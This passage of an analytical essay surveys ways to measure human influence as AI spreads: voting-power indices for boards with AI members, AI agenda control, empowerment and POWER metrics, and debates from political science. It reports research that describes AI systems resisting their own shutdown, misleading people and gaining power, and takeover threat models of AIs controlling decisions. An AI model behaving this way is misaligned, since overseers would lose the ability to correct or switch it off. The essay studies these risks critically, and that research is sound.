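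Correlation can also extend across institutions, and measuring each institution separately would miss it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that a few companies and a few models will probably dominate AI agents at first, so a few decision-makers would in effect replace millions. According to the paper, this could either concentrate power in small groups of people or take it away from people altogether. Suppose that a thousand boards each have four human members and one copy of the same model. The AI's index is 20% on each board. But if the humans vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way, the model is pivotal on about 375 boards at any one time, while a person who sits on one board can be pivotal only there.

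The Banzhaf index, on which all these figures depend, treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if members tossed coins. In a large electorate, this can make a small bloc look very powerful. If 10,000 people toss coins, the gap between yes and no will be under 200 about 95% of the time, so a bloc of 200 identical AI votes would nearly always decide the result with 2% of the vote. If each person instead had a 55% chance of voting yes, the gap would be around 1,000 and the bloc would almost never matter. The index is useful for comparing voting rules when nobody knows what the votes will be about, but it is a poor guide to influence over a question on which people already lean one way.

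### Agenda control

Suppose people hold all five seats again, but an AI chooses what they vote on. It reads a hundred proposals and shortlists three. Every coalition is human and the human index is 100%, yet 97 proposals have failed without any person seeing them. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three routes, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

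The AI may not even need to exclude any options. Suppose two members prefer A to B to C, two prefer B to C to A, and one prefers C to A to B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the board votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third will win. An AI that sets the order of voting can therefore get any of the three results without casting a vote. The members could defend themselves by voting tactically, but they would need to know each other's preferences and see what the AI was doing.

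One response is to count the AI agenda-setter as a member with a veto. A proposal then passes only if the AI lists it and at least three of the five humans vote for it. There are still ten minimal coalitions, each now made up of the AI and three humans. The AI is pivotal in all 16 combinations in which at least three humans vote yes. Each human is pivotal in six, so the five humans together have 30 of the 46 pivotal votes, or about 65%. This is a considerable improvement on the reading of 100%.

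The same method can measure how much influence a safeguard restores. Suppose four humans together may list and pass a proposal that the AI left out. A motion now needs either the AI and three humans or four humans without it, which is the same as any four votes out of six. The AI therefore has the same voting power as any other member, and the human total rises to 83%. In theory, the right to add options restores about half of the influence people lost. But they can use the right only if they know what the AI left out, so their actual share may be much closer to the 65% they had without it.

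A yes-or-no model that treats the AI as a member with a veto also ignores the content of proposals, which an agenda-setter can choose to suit itself. Suppose the current budget is 20, the middle member of the board wants 50, and each member votes for whichever figure is closer to their own ideal. If members could propose any figure, the board would settle on 50. But if an AI that favours high spending makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can propose 79, because 79 is slightly closer to 50 than 20 is. The board approves the proposal by a free vote, and the result is 29 higher than the members would have chosen. The Banzhaf index doesn't measure this gap, because the AI has the same veto whatever level of spending it favours.

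A better measure of agenda control would compare the board's choice with what it would have chosen from a full list. A company could test this by giving its board all the proposals for a random sample of decisions and the AI's shortlist for the rest. If the two sets of decisions were similar, the AI would mostly be saving the board time. The test assumes that AI hasn't already shaped what the members want, and it would be impractical where the full list is too long to read.

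Secretaries, civil servants and committee chairs also controlled agendas long before AI, by choosing which options reached the people who decide. An AI that replaces a civil servant removes some human influence even if the minister's influence stays the same. But five people cannot read a thousand applications, and an AI that filters them by criteria the five have chosen may give them more influence than they had before. The measure therefore has to account for who sets the criteria and whether anyone can inspect the rejected applications.

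### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux's model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. They propose this end state as a reference point that researchers can use to monitor how far institutions are from a loss that people could not reverse.

Three identical AIs on a board of five are close to being decisive for every choice, since together they settle everything the board votes on. But the shareholders may still be able to dismiss them. To be fully decisive, the AIs would also have to control who decides in future.

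A decision can have a single minimal coalition even when no AI is involved. If a jury of twelve people must be unanimous either to convict or to acquit, its only minimal coalition is all twelve jurors, and every juror is indispensable. The end state is therefore alarming only if the coalition consists of AIs or a very small number of people, so a researcher would also need to check the coalition's size and composition.

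The distance to the end state may also be hard to use as a warning. If the five-member board has two identical AIs, four minimal majorities are possible, made up of either the three humans or the AI pair and any one human. If a third identical AI replaces a human, the only minimal majority is the three AIs. A board could therefore look reasonably safe until a single appointment brought it to the end state.

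Boudreaux gave RAND three reasons why people might be unable to recover from the end state. The AIs would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be very costly. Only the first reason comes directly from the structure of the coalitions. The other two explain why Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to test whether they could actually restore human decision-making.

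Research on voting rules gives some support to the first reason. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) assumes that people care only about their own power, and asks which rules would survive when a group has the power to change them. It proves that a rule with only one minimal coalition is stable. The members of that coalition already have all the power, so no change can benefit one of them without harming another. It also proves that a rule that gives nobody a veto, such as ordinary majority rule, is unstable.

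*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) models a group whose members prefer whichever voting rule makes them more likely to get their way. If they expect future votes to be like independent coin tosses, and might vote either way on rules they like equally, only dictatorship is stable. A series of changes could lead from any other rule to dictatorship.

However, this path may be possible without being likely. When Gafni assumes instead that indifferent members keep the existing rule, at least one alternative to dictatorship also survives. The members in his model also don't think ahead, and he notes that people who expected change to end in a dictatorship might avoid any change. Majority rule has also lasted a long time in many countries. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* suggests that political parties evolved to stabilise constitutions that would otherwise be unstable.

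Gafni also considers groups that care about making correct decisions, not only about winning. They have a reason to include more people, because the majority of a large group can be right more often than any one member. He finds that the stable ruling group shrinks as its members become better at judging. Someone who is right 60% of the time could gain up to 40 percentage points in accuracy from a very large group of equally good independent judges, but someone who is right 95% of the time could gain at most five. If the result carries over to AI, more accurate systems would weaken one of the main reasons for consulting many people.

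The theorems apply to AI only if AI systems care about keeping power. A system that reliably voted to give up its seat when people asked would not behave like the members of either model. People might then be able to reverse a situation that formally matched the end state, so a researcher would need to know how the AIs would vote on their own removal.

### Formal and actual power

To apply the metrics to real institutions, researchers must find out who can actually settle a decision. This is probably easiest in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which govern blockchain systems through voting rules written into software. Members typically vote with tokens, so a researcher can count each holder's votes. Gafni describes research on four major DAOs in which the three or four largest holders could together decide almost every vote, which shows that minimal coalition size can be measured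 in practice.

Even here, coalitions can change quickly. Other research that Gafni cites found that the balance of tokens shifted shortly before the decision in over 14% of motions, so an earlier count might have identified the wrong coalition. Researchers also can't tell from the tokens whether their holder is a person or an AI, which makes a coalition's composition much harder to measure than its size.

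Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, already has an AI on its board. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights, and its Board of Directors page lists seven people alongside SKAI. If all eight have equal votes and decide by simple majority, the minimal coalition has grown from four members to five. Judged by size alone, power might therefore seem more widely spread. Of the 56 minimal coalitions, 21 are all human and none is all AI, and the human index is 87.5%.

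SKAI's formal 12.5% share of the vote could overstate or understate its influence. The state is the fund's only shareholder and appointed SKAI on a pilot basis, so it can presumably remove SKAI if it dislikes the results. But according to Samruk-Kazyna, SKAI also analyses regulatory documents and the board's decisions since 2008. If the seven human directors rely on that analysis, SKAI might have much more influence than its single vote suggests.

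Written rules are therefore only a starting point. Voting records can show which members tend to vote together, but boards often reach agreement before they vote, and when a board of eight votes unanimously, no single member could have changed the result. A director who is always on the winning side may be powerful or may simply agree with everybody. An experiment would be more informative, such as showing directors past cases with the AI's recommendation reversed and counting how many directors follow it. Boudreaux told RAND that the researchers are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. He also suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations.

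A researcher also needs to identify who can change the rules. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* separates the rule for ordinary decisions from the rule for amending the constitution. People might let AIs settle nearly all ordinary matters and still keep their influence through sole control of amendments. Gafni doubts that this separation is reliable, because ordinary votes can change how an institution works without formally amending anything. For instance, an AI majority might cut the budget of the committee that reviews it. The committee would keep its formal powers but might no longer be able to use them.

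Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in the decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions, such as military ones. Suppose a board has two humans and three identical AIs, and a motion needs a majority that includes at least one human. This requirement raises the human index from zero to 40%. The humans can then block what the AIs want, but they still cannot pass anything without the AIs. A human member who always agreed with the AIs would also satisfy the requirement, and the AIs would then get their way as often as before.

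## The view that influence is the ability to set goals and reach them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably, or to "set and get goals" for short. People can therefore hold every vote and still lack control. A council can vote unanimously for a bridge, but it will not get one if nobody can build it.

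Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. A lottery winner did not control the draw, because they could not count on winning again. Someone who achieves only the goals that others choose for them also lacks control, however well they do it.

### Four conditions for control

Chin and colleagues give four conditions for control. People must be able to set goals and to change goals that fail or stop mattering. They need a working control loop, meaning that they can repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and act on the decision. They also need what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which is enough different responses to deal with whatever might get in their way. A heating system lacks requisite variety if it can cope with a mild winter but not a blizzard, or if it checks the temperature only once a year.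 The fourth condition is that the smaller goals that people or machines pursue on someone's behalf must serve the larger ones. A delivery company that wants parcels to arrive on time needs drivers who share that goal while they are working.

On this view, people can control an outcome without controlling the AI that produces it. For example, people who can't steer the AI that runs a power grid could still control their electricity supply, provided that they can reliably get the supply they want and can change their minds about what they want.

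People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence swamped the courts, judges could no longer reliably reach sound verdicts, but no AI would be deciding cases either. Chin and colleagues give the example of Klarna, a payments company whose AI system reportedly did the work of 700 customer service agents. The system handled routine queries quickly, but service got much worse in unusual cases, and Klarna went back to hiring people. A count of decisive coalitions would miss the loss of control in both examples, because the same people make the decisions before and after.

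However, the definition may fail to detect a slow decline in influence. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as attainable, and they treat changing one's goals as part of control. In one of their examples, a job applicant keeps failing and decides to claim unemployment benefits instead. If AI had taken the jobs, this would look very much like relative disempowerment, yet the applicant has set a new goal and can reliably reach it. By this definition, people who lowered their goals as their abilities shrank would remain in control throughout. Chin and colleagues do count it as a failure when people replace productive goals with unproductive ones, but somebody must then judge which goals are productive. A more promising solution is to fix a range of goals in advance and ask how many of them people could reach, whether or not anyone currently wants to.

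### Humanity as a whole

Chin and colleagues apply the same four conditions to individuals, organised groups and humanity. Humanity has no central authority, and its goals mostly emerge from billions of people arguing with and imitating one another. But it can still have something like a control loop. For example, people detected that chemicals known as CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, agreed to ban them and enforced the ban. The layer is now gradually recovering.

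The most concrete worry under this view is that humanity will lose its requisite variety, the range of responses it needs to handle different problems. Societies have been resilient partly because different people and institutions make different mistakes. By late 2025, three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the large language models that businesses accessed through programming interfaces. AIs that vote the same way may also make the same mistakes, and there may be nobody left to correct them.

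AI could also change humanity's goals. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. The experiment shows that a ranking system can influence what people want, but not that the users lost control, since newspapers and neighbours change people's minds too.

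It is much harder to tell when humanity has lost control than when Klarna has. Chin and colleagues allow researchers to infer a group's goals from its behaviour, but then almost any failure could be counted as success at a different goal. If emissions keep rising, humanity may be failing to protect the climate or succeeding in getting cheap energy. A test would need goals that people had stated beforehand. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals are a possible source, and Chin and colleagues accept that the UN can be said to have acted for humanity in setting them. But people miss such targets for many reasons unrelated to AI.

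### Empowerment in bits

Mathematical measures of influence avoid inferring goals from behaviour, and the oldest of them doesn't use goals at all. In *Empowerment* (2005), the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity that would explain why sugar matters to a bacterium, social status to a chimpanzee and money to a person. They proposed that each gives its owner more options, and measured those options with information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through unreliable channels.

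They treat an agent's actions as the message and what the agent later senses as the signal received. Let *A* be the actions and *S* the later state that the agent senses. The mutual information between them is

*I*(*A*; *S*) = Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s*|*a*) log₂ [*p*(*s*|*a*) / *p*(*s*)],

where the sum runs over all actions *a* and all states *s*. It is the number of bits that someone who saw the result would learn, on average, about which action the agent took. Empowerment is the largest value this can have for any way of choosing the actions. It is zero if the agent's actions make no difference to what it senses.

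Suppose a remote control has four buttons that each always produce a different result. Anyone who saw the result could tell which button the owner had pressed. Identifying one of four equally likely buttons takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the owner's empowerment is 2 bits. If two buttons did the same thing, there would be three distinct results and empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If, with the original four buttons, half of all presses produced one of the four results at random, empowerment would be about 0.45 bits. If every press produced a random result, empowerment would be zero, even if the results had large effects.

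Results count only if the owner can see them. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can make a neuron in their own brain fire but never notices any effect. A neurosurgeon might say that the person controls the neuron, but this control adds nothing to their empowerment. However, the owner doesn't need to know in advance what the buttons do. The remote scores two bits whether its owner has read the manual or presses buttons at random.

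Empowerment also counts trivial results as much as important ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways an AI could assist a person who has one of four possible goals and three moves to reach it. In the first, the AI lets the person flip seven switches that have nothing to do with any of the goals, and blocks everything else. In the second, the AI freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the four goals. The person's empowerment is 9 bits in the first case and about 3.7 bits in the second, so an AI that maximised human empowerment would choose the switches. Similarly, an app might give its users hundreds of display settings but no way to change anything they cared about.

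### POWER and the average goal

The obvious remedy is to include goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to show that AI systems with a wide range of goals would tend to gain power and avoid being switched off, so they needed a definition of power. They define POWER, which they write in capitals, as the average value that an agent could obtain if it pursued each of many possible goals as well as possible. In symbols, the POWER of a state *s* is

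(1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R* is a randomly chosen goal, which assigns a reward to every state. *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can get from *s* onwards, and γ, a number between zero and one, sets how much future rewards count. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can't control. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches one.

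Suppose that each button on the remote leads to a different permanent result, and that each result is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. With one button, the owner gets 1/2 on average. With two, they can choose the better result and get 2/3 on average. With four, the average rises to 4/5, as each extra button adds less than the one before.

POWER depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that even a dead end an agent can never leave has the maximum POWER if the only goal considered is to be there. They therefore prove results that hold for most weightings of the goals. This suits their purpose but would not give a researcher a number for a particular country.

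A more serious problem for measuring disempowerment is that POWER can reflect luck rather than control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) notes that a state can have high POWER because rewards arrive whatever the agent does. If an AI gave people everything they could want but ignored all their instructions, they would have maximum POWER but zero empowerment. The original statement of the thesis confuses satisfaction with influence in much the same way. The same paper criticizes empowerment for the opposite reason, because a loss of bits doesn't show what people can still achieve by their own standards.

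### The remote control to the universe

David Krueger, who co-wrote the original gradual disempowerment paper, describes another problem in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. If an AI gave someone a remote control to the universe but didn't explain the buttons, that person would not be particularly empowered. Krueger thinks researchers can try the formal measures, but warns that they may be unsuitable as goals for an AI, which could raise the score by handing out such remotes.

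Both measures overstate what the remote's owner can do if the four buttons are unlabelled. Empowerment is still 2 bits, and POWER is still 4/5 because it assumes that the owner always makes the best choice. An owner who pressed a button at random would get 1/2 on average, the same as with a single button.

People can learn what the buttons on a television remote do by trying them, because mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo. With a remote control to the universe, the first button pressed might cause a disaster that prevents any further attempts. Not knowing what an action will do therefore matters most when the action is irreversible, as some decisions about military or economic systems may be.

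False beliefs can be even worse than ignorance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with two possible goals who reaches whichever one they want 90% of the time. Then someone swaps the connections, so that trying for one goal produces the other. An observer who knew about the swap would still learn 0.9 bits from the result about which goal the person wanted, the same as before, but the person's success rate would fall to zero. They could recover completely by learning about the swap, so the whole loss comes from not knowing about it.

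### Human power as an objective for AI

A measure that includes knowledge has to start from what people would actually do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose one. For each goal *g* that a person might have, they estimate *C*(*g*), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The estimate uses a model of human behaviour that can include ignorance, mistakes and expectations about other people. The person's power in bits is

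log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ is greater than one, so that reliable options count for more than long shots. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of two. Someone who can choose between *k* goals and be certain of success has log₂ *k* bits.

In this metric, the remote is much more valuable to an owner who knows what its buttons do. Heitzig and Potham require that the present state of the world satisfy at least one goal, so suppose there is a fifth goal, leaving everything as it is, which the owner has already reached. Ignoring the discount, an owner who understands the buttons can be sure of reaching any of the five goals and has log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. An owner who has one press and no idea what the buttons do has a one in four chance of reaching each of the other four goals. The sum is then 1 + 4 × (1/4)² = 1.25, which gives about 0.3 bits. Knowing what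 the buttons do therefore adds exactly 2 bits.

The metric also takes into account that people can have too many options. An AI that maximised empowerment would offer as many as possible, but people make more mistakes when they have many options to choose from. Heitzig and Potham show that an AI using their metric would stop adding options at some point. It would also sometimes ask people to confirm an order before obeying it, in case they had given it by mistake.

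Heitzig and Potham intend the metric as an objective for AI, so they examine how an AI pursuing it would behave. They expect much of its behaviour to be helpful, such as following instructions, respecting social norms and sharing resources fairly. But they also list some worrying side effects. In their model, the AI usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might mislead people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them cooperate. It might also gain more power for itself than it gives people, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand.

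Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power as the metric defines it. This is a fair answer if the metric is right, but the effects are also reasons to doubt the metric. A society that could not switch off its AI would have lost a very important form of influence, yet the metric could record the change as a gain. The metric also leaves out the AI's own power, so it could rise even while humans were losing power relative to AI. It would have to accompany a measure of how much AI systems can do.

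Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, are cautious about using any of these quantities as an objective. They recommend their own measurement for monitoring but not for training, because an AI rewarded for a high score might learn to distort it.

### Whether people can predict a system

A simpler test, suggested by Krueger, is whether people can predict important features of a system's behaviour. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI call this simulatability. They might measure it by showing people a series of cases, asking what the system would do in each, and comparing the answers with what it did. If loan applicants could once predict which changes to their finances would get them a loan, and no longer can, they have probably lost some influence over whether they get one.

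Krueger gives the example of a painter, who has a picture in mind and can produce something close to it, whereas people who make art by prompting current AI models mostly choose from what appears. A reader of the post similarly compared a piano with a computer program that generates sound waves directly. The program can produce any sound, including everything a piano can play, but most people would find it much easier to compose at the piano. The program would score higher than the piano on empowerment but probably lower on predictability.

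However, people can predict many things that they can't influence. Prisoners may know exactly when the guards will lock their cells. Researchers would therefore have to check whether the outcome would have been different if people had acted differently.

People can also benefit from a system that they can't predict in detail, as patients do from a good doctor. People taking the test should therefore predict whether they will get what they asked for, not how the system will do it. Krueger's phrase "important attributes" allows for this, but somebody still has to decide which attributes are important.

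### Estimates for a whole society

Nobody has calculated any of these measures for a society. Heitzig and Potham work with small models in which they can list every state, and they leave methods for larger settings to a later paper. The measures also depend on what people could do, while records contain only what they did, so better computers would not solve the whole problem. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) makes the same point about a single agent, whose empowerment depends on actions it may never take. Suppose that voters in one country could dismiss their government but are happy with it, while the government in another country would ignore the result if it lost an election. Both governments stay in office, and the records may look the same until voters turn against one of them.

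Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a partial solution for individual AI systems. They take two figures from records of use: how often people achieve the goal they were pursuing, *P*, and how often they would achieve it by chance, *Q*. The quantity

*P* log₂(*P*/*Q*) + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(1 − *Q*))

is then a minimum for the number of bits that the outcomes reveal about people's goals. If there are four goals and every outcome satisfies exactly one of them, *Q* is 25%. A success rate of 70% gives about 0.64 bits, and a fall to 40% reduces this to about 0.08. But a system that always frustrated its users would score about 0.42 bits, because its outcomes would still reveal what they had not wanted. The two rates are therefore probably more useful than the bits. Researchers would also have to know what each person was trying to do, and anyone who had given up trying would not appear in the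 records.

Another approach is to ask people who makes their decisions. *Concepts and Measures of Agency Empowerment and Related Issues* (2022) describes household surveys that do this for health care, large purchases and visits to relatives. The possible answers include the respondent, their partner, both together and someone else. Adding AI to the list would be cheap and allow comparisons over time. Krueger likewise suggests interviews, partly because figures on AI use don't show whether the use has empowered people. But respondents may say they decide something only because nobody has yet opposed them, and they may not know how much an AI has shaped their choice.

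Adding up even perfect measurements of individuals' influence would not give a measure for society as a whole. Any one customer of a bank can withdraw all their savings today, but the customers cannot all do so at once. *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a post on LessWrong, reports a proof that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss. It need not be scarce in the same sense when all the players want the same thing. Most of social life is between these extremes, so total influence depends on how much people's goals conflict.

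Helping one person can therefore harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 simulated layouts in which an AI that maximised its user's empowerment reduced that of a bystander. When the AI instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. But across all the layouts, the user achieved less than before. If millions of people each had an assistant that maximised only their own empowerment, a survey of satisfied users might show rising influence while they were all hindering one another.

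Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power gives most weight to those with the least. With one setting of the formula, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the average is still 2 bits, but the combined score falls to just below zero. This would help to show whether AI was concentrating power in a few people. Heitzig and Potham also mention measuring what groups can achieve together, which matters because no individual could have saved the ozone layer.

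A more practical method might be to give a random sample of people the same list of tasks every few years and count how many they complete. The tasks could include getting a human official to review a refused benefit, moving a business to a different AI provider, or having a false record corrected. Because the list would stay the same, a decline in influence could be detected even if people had lowered their goals, and asking people to try the tasks would reveal abilities they rarely use. But the results would show only what a few people could do while everyone else behaved as usual. An office that can review ten refusals a week might handle every request from the sample and still be unable to help if thousands of people appealed.

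## The view that no measure of influence is free of values

A fixed list of tasks could show that people can do less than before, but someone has to choose which tasks to list. One author might include getting a refused benefit reviewed and leave out founding a trade union, and another might do the reverse. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about whether such choices make every measure of power partly a moral or political judgement. If they do, measuring influence may not avoid the disputes about values it was meant to avoid.

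### Power over decisions and over the agenda

The political scientist Robert Dahl tried to make power as measurable as possible. In 1957, Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, proposed that one person has power over another to the extent that the first can make the second do something they would not have done anyway. The amount of power is the difference between two probabilities:

*M* = P(B does *x* if A acts) − P(B does *x* if A does not act).

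In Dahl's example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a polite request doesn't change this. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99%. The threat therefore gives Dahl a power of 0.98, which can be calculated without judging whether the book is worth reading.

Comparing two people's power is harder. Dahl could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from parking there too long. He thought a researcher could say who had more power only by treating the two cases as comparable, and that whether to do so depended on the purpose of the research.

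Dahl's own data show that who counts as more powerful can depend on how much each subject matters. He and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by their apparent influence on Senate votes from 1946 to 1954. Senator Magnuson was in the top three on foreign policy but near the bottom on tax, while Senator Millikin was second on tax but in the lower half on foreign policy.

The ranking also relied on how senators voted, because records of what they did beforehand were scarce. Dahl pointed out that a "chameleon" who always guessed how the majority would vote, and voted the same way, would rank first without influencing anybody. An official who approves whatever an AI would do anyway could look powerful for the same reason.

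Dahl went on to study city politics in New Haven, where he recorded who got proposals adopted and who blocked them. He found that different groups prevailed on different issues. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, objected that this method misses the power to keep issues from coming up at all. An AI that shortlists proposals would also have this power. In New Haven, a citizens' commission never initiated or vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this as evidence that it had almost no power. But the mayor may have proposed only what he knew the commission would accept, in which case it was very powerful even though the record of decisions would be the same.

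Bachrach and Baratz (1963) added in *Decisions and Nondecisions* that some methods determine the answer in advance. If everybody who takes part in a decision counts as having power, researchers will always find that power is widely spread. Even a farmer who sells a thousandth of one per cent of the wheat supply would count as having power, because buyers and other sellers take that wheat into account.

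Their critics replied that infinitely many things don't happen, so an observer will probably choose which ones are significant according to their own politics. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that the idea also confuses covert control with a general bias in the system. This distinction is useful for AI, since a company that trains its model to avoid a subject is exercising control, while a model that rarely raises a subject because few people write about it may only be repeating an existing bias.

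### Power over what people want

In *Power: A Radical View*, first published in 1974, Lukes (2021) argues that both sides missed the most effective kind of power, which is influence over what people want. People may accept their place in society because they can't imagine an alternative, because it seems natural, or because they believe God intended it. There is then no conflict for Dahl to observe or grievance for Bachrach and Baratz to uncover.

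This is the hardest kind of power for a descriptive measure to detect, because people whose wants it has changed may get everything they want. Suppose people want ten things from their government and get four. If a persuasive AI then leads them to stop wanting the other six, a measure based on the share of wants satisfied would rise from 40% to 100%, although the government has done nothing new.

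The other measures do little better. Heitzig and Potham's metric, for example, counts what people could achieve if they tried. It might not change at all, because people might still be able to get the other six things if they wanted them. A count of decisive coalitions would not change either, since the voters are still human.

On Lukes's original definition, A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. He argues that people affect one another constantly, so any concept of power has to pick out the effects that matter, which requires values. Saying that something is in a person's interests already gives a reason in its favour. A liberal usually takes people's interests to be the policies they openly support, a reformist also counts wants that the political system ignores, and a radical asks what people would want if they could choose for themselves. The three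 could agree about what happened and still disagree about who had power, so Lukes calls the concept "ineradicably evaluative".

Lukes doesn't think this makes claims about power untestable. A researcher needs evidence that people would otherwise have wanted or done something different, and of how somebody prevented it. His main example is Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in American cities. Gary and East Chicago were neighbouring cities in Indiana, equally polluted and with similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. Crenson argued that US Steel dominated Gary, and that its reputation for power was enough to keep people from raising the issue. Interviews with political leaders in 51 cities supported this, since pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had such a reputation.

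Gary is a fairly easy case, because almost everyone would rather not breathe poison, at least if they can have clean air without losing their jobs. Where values differ more, Lukes suggests looking at what people do when they have a chance to escape. At various times, large numbers of Untouchables in India converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality. This suggests that they had not accepted their place in the caste system, even if they seemed to. Lukes admits that evidence of this kind is never conclusive.

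The same test could apply to AI. The experiment on X's algorithmic feed, for example, had a comparison group, but it can't show whether the change in users' attitudes was against their interests unless someone decides which group was judging more freely. Such comparisons will also become harder as AI spreads, because it may eventually influence what everyone wants.

Lukes later decided that his definition was mistaken. He came to see power as a capacity, which people may never use or may use to benefit others. Acting against people's interests is only one kind of power, which he calls domination. This seems to weaken the case that every measure must depend on values, since a researcher can ask what somebody is able to do without first deciding whose interests it would harm. But Lukes still holds that disagreements about power are partly moral and political, and the problem remains that others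 can shape what people want.

### The attempt to measure women's empowerment

Development researchers have faced these problems for decades in trying to measure women's empowerment. *Organising Concepts of 'Women's Empowerment' for Measurement* (Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall, 2018) describes a newly married couple in Nepal who want a child. The wife would like to finish university and get a job, but worries that she would have too little time for the child. Her husband proposes that she give up her studies and stay at home. An assessor could call this proposal disempowering, because it leaves her future income under his control, or empowering, because it spares her from combining study and childcare with very little money. Which description the assessor chooses depends partly on the assessor's values.

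Averaging the two answers would not help. Gram and colleagues imagine a woman with medical training who gives up her career because her husband forbids her to work, but is satisfied because she wants to please him. She scores zero on opportunity and high on satisfaction, so an average would rate her as about half empowered. That would be wrong on either view. Those who care about opportunity, for example, think she never had the chance to find out whether she would prefer life as a doctor.

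In 1995, the United Nations Development Programme introduced the Gender Empowerment Measure, an index that compared countries by women's share of seats in parliament, their share of managerial and professional jobs, and their income. *Measuring Women's Empowerment* (Charmes and Wieringa, 2003) argues that the index left out violations of women's rights and everything to do with the body, sexuality, religion and culture. Barbados ranked twelfth in the world, ahead of Switzerland and Japan, although one scholar there described the country's attitudes to women as openly misogynist.

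Even the indicators that the index included could mislead. Several socialist countries reserved seats in parliament for women, and women's share of seats dropped sharply after the fall of the Berlin Wall. Charmes and Wieringa argue that women's real power fell much less, because they had little of it even while they held the seats. A rule that reserved board seats for humans could similarly make human influence look greater than it was if AI systems made the real decisions elsewhere.

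The index also formally gave its three parts equal weight, but income varied much more between countries than the other two, so it had the most effect on the results. An index of human influence could easily have the same fault. If the human share of popular content moved by 30 points in a decade and labour's share of income moved by three, an equally weighted average would mostly reflect the change in content, even if the index's designers thought income just as important.

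*The Construction of a New Twin Set of Indices on Women’s Empowerment* (Azcona, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) reports the further criticism that the measure was elitist. It counted women in high economic and political positions but not women in local government, partly because the data did not exist. A later UN index was hard to interpret because it combined an absolute measure, the rate of death in childbirth, with comparisons between women and men. The 2025 proposal therefore uses two indices, one for the gap between women and men and one for how empowered women are overall. Relative and absolute disempowerment probably need separate measures for the same reason.

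Thirty years of revision have not produced a measure that everybody accepts. But the criticisms have often led to better data or clearer definitions, which suggests that the dispute is not entirely about values.

### Where values enter

A measure of human influence requires at least four choices that depend partly on values. The first is which decisions count. Filling a pothole removes people's ability to fall into it, as Gram and colleagues note, but nobody would call that disempowerment. Most cases are less obvious. If AI sets the temperature in every office and people still decide who goes to prison, a researcher might reasonably ignore the temperature. Some researchers would also ignore who decides what people watch in the evening, while others would consider it central.

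Each decision that counts then needs a weight that reflects how many people it affects and how much it matters to them.

A researcher also has to decide whether to measure influence against what people want now, what they wanted before AI, or what they would want if they thought carefully. Charmes and Wieringa identify women's "real interests" with the UN convention on discrimination against women. This standard is open and easy to check, but it assigns interests to women who may reject parts of the convention. Using each woman's own wants also gives odd results. Gram and colleagues describe one woman who believes communities should force women to undergo genital mutilation and another who thinks every woman should choose for herself. If the first is forced to undergo it and the second refuses it, both get what they want and would score the same.

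The last choice is what counts as manipulation. Lukes could not decide whether rational persuasion is a form of power, because it changes what people do but they accept the reasons for themselves. People's politics also affect which desires they regard as authentic. Gram and colleagues cite a study in which American students read about a devout Christian who tried to suppress his homosexual desires. Conservative students tended to see his religious principles as his true self, while liberal students tended to see his desires that way. Judges deciding whether an AI had changed somebody's "real" values might well divide along the same political lines.

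### Choosing the question and fixing the answer

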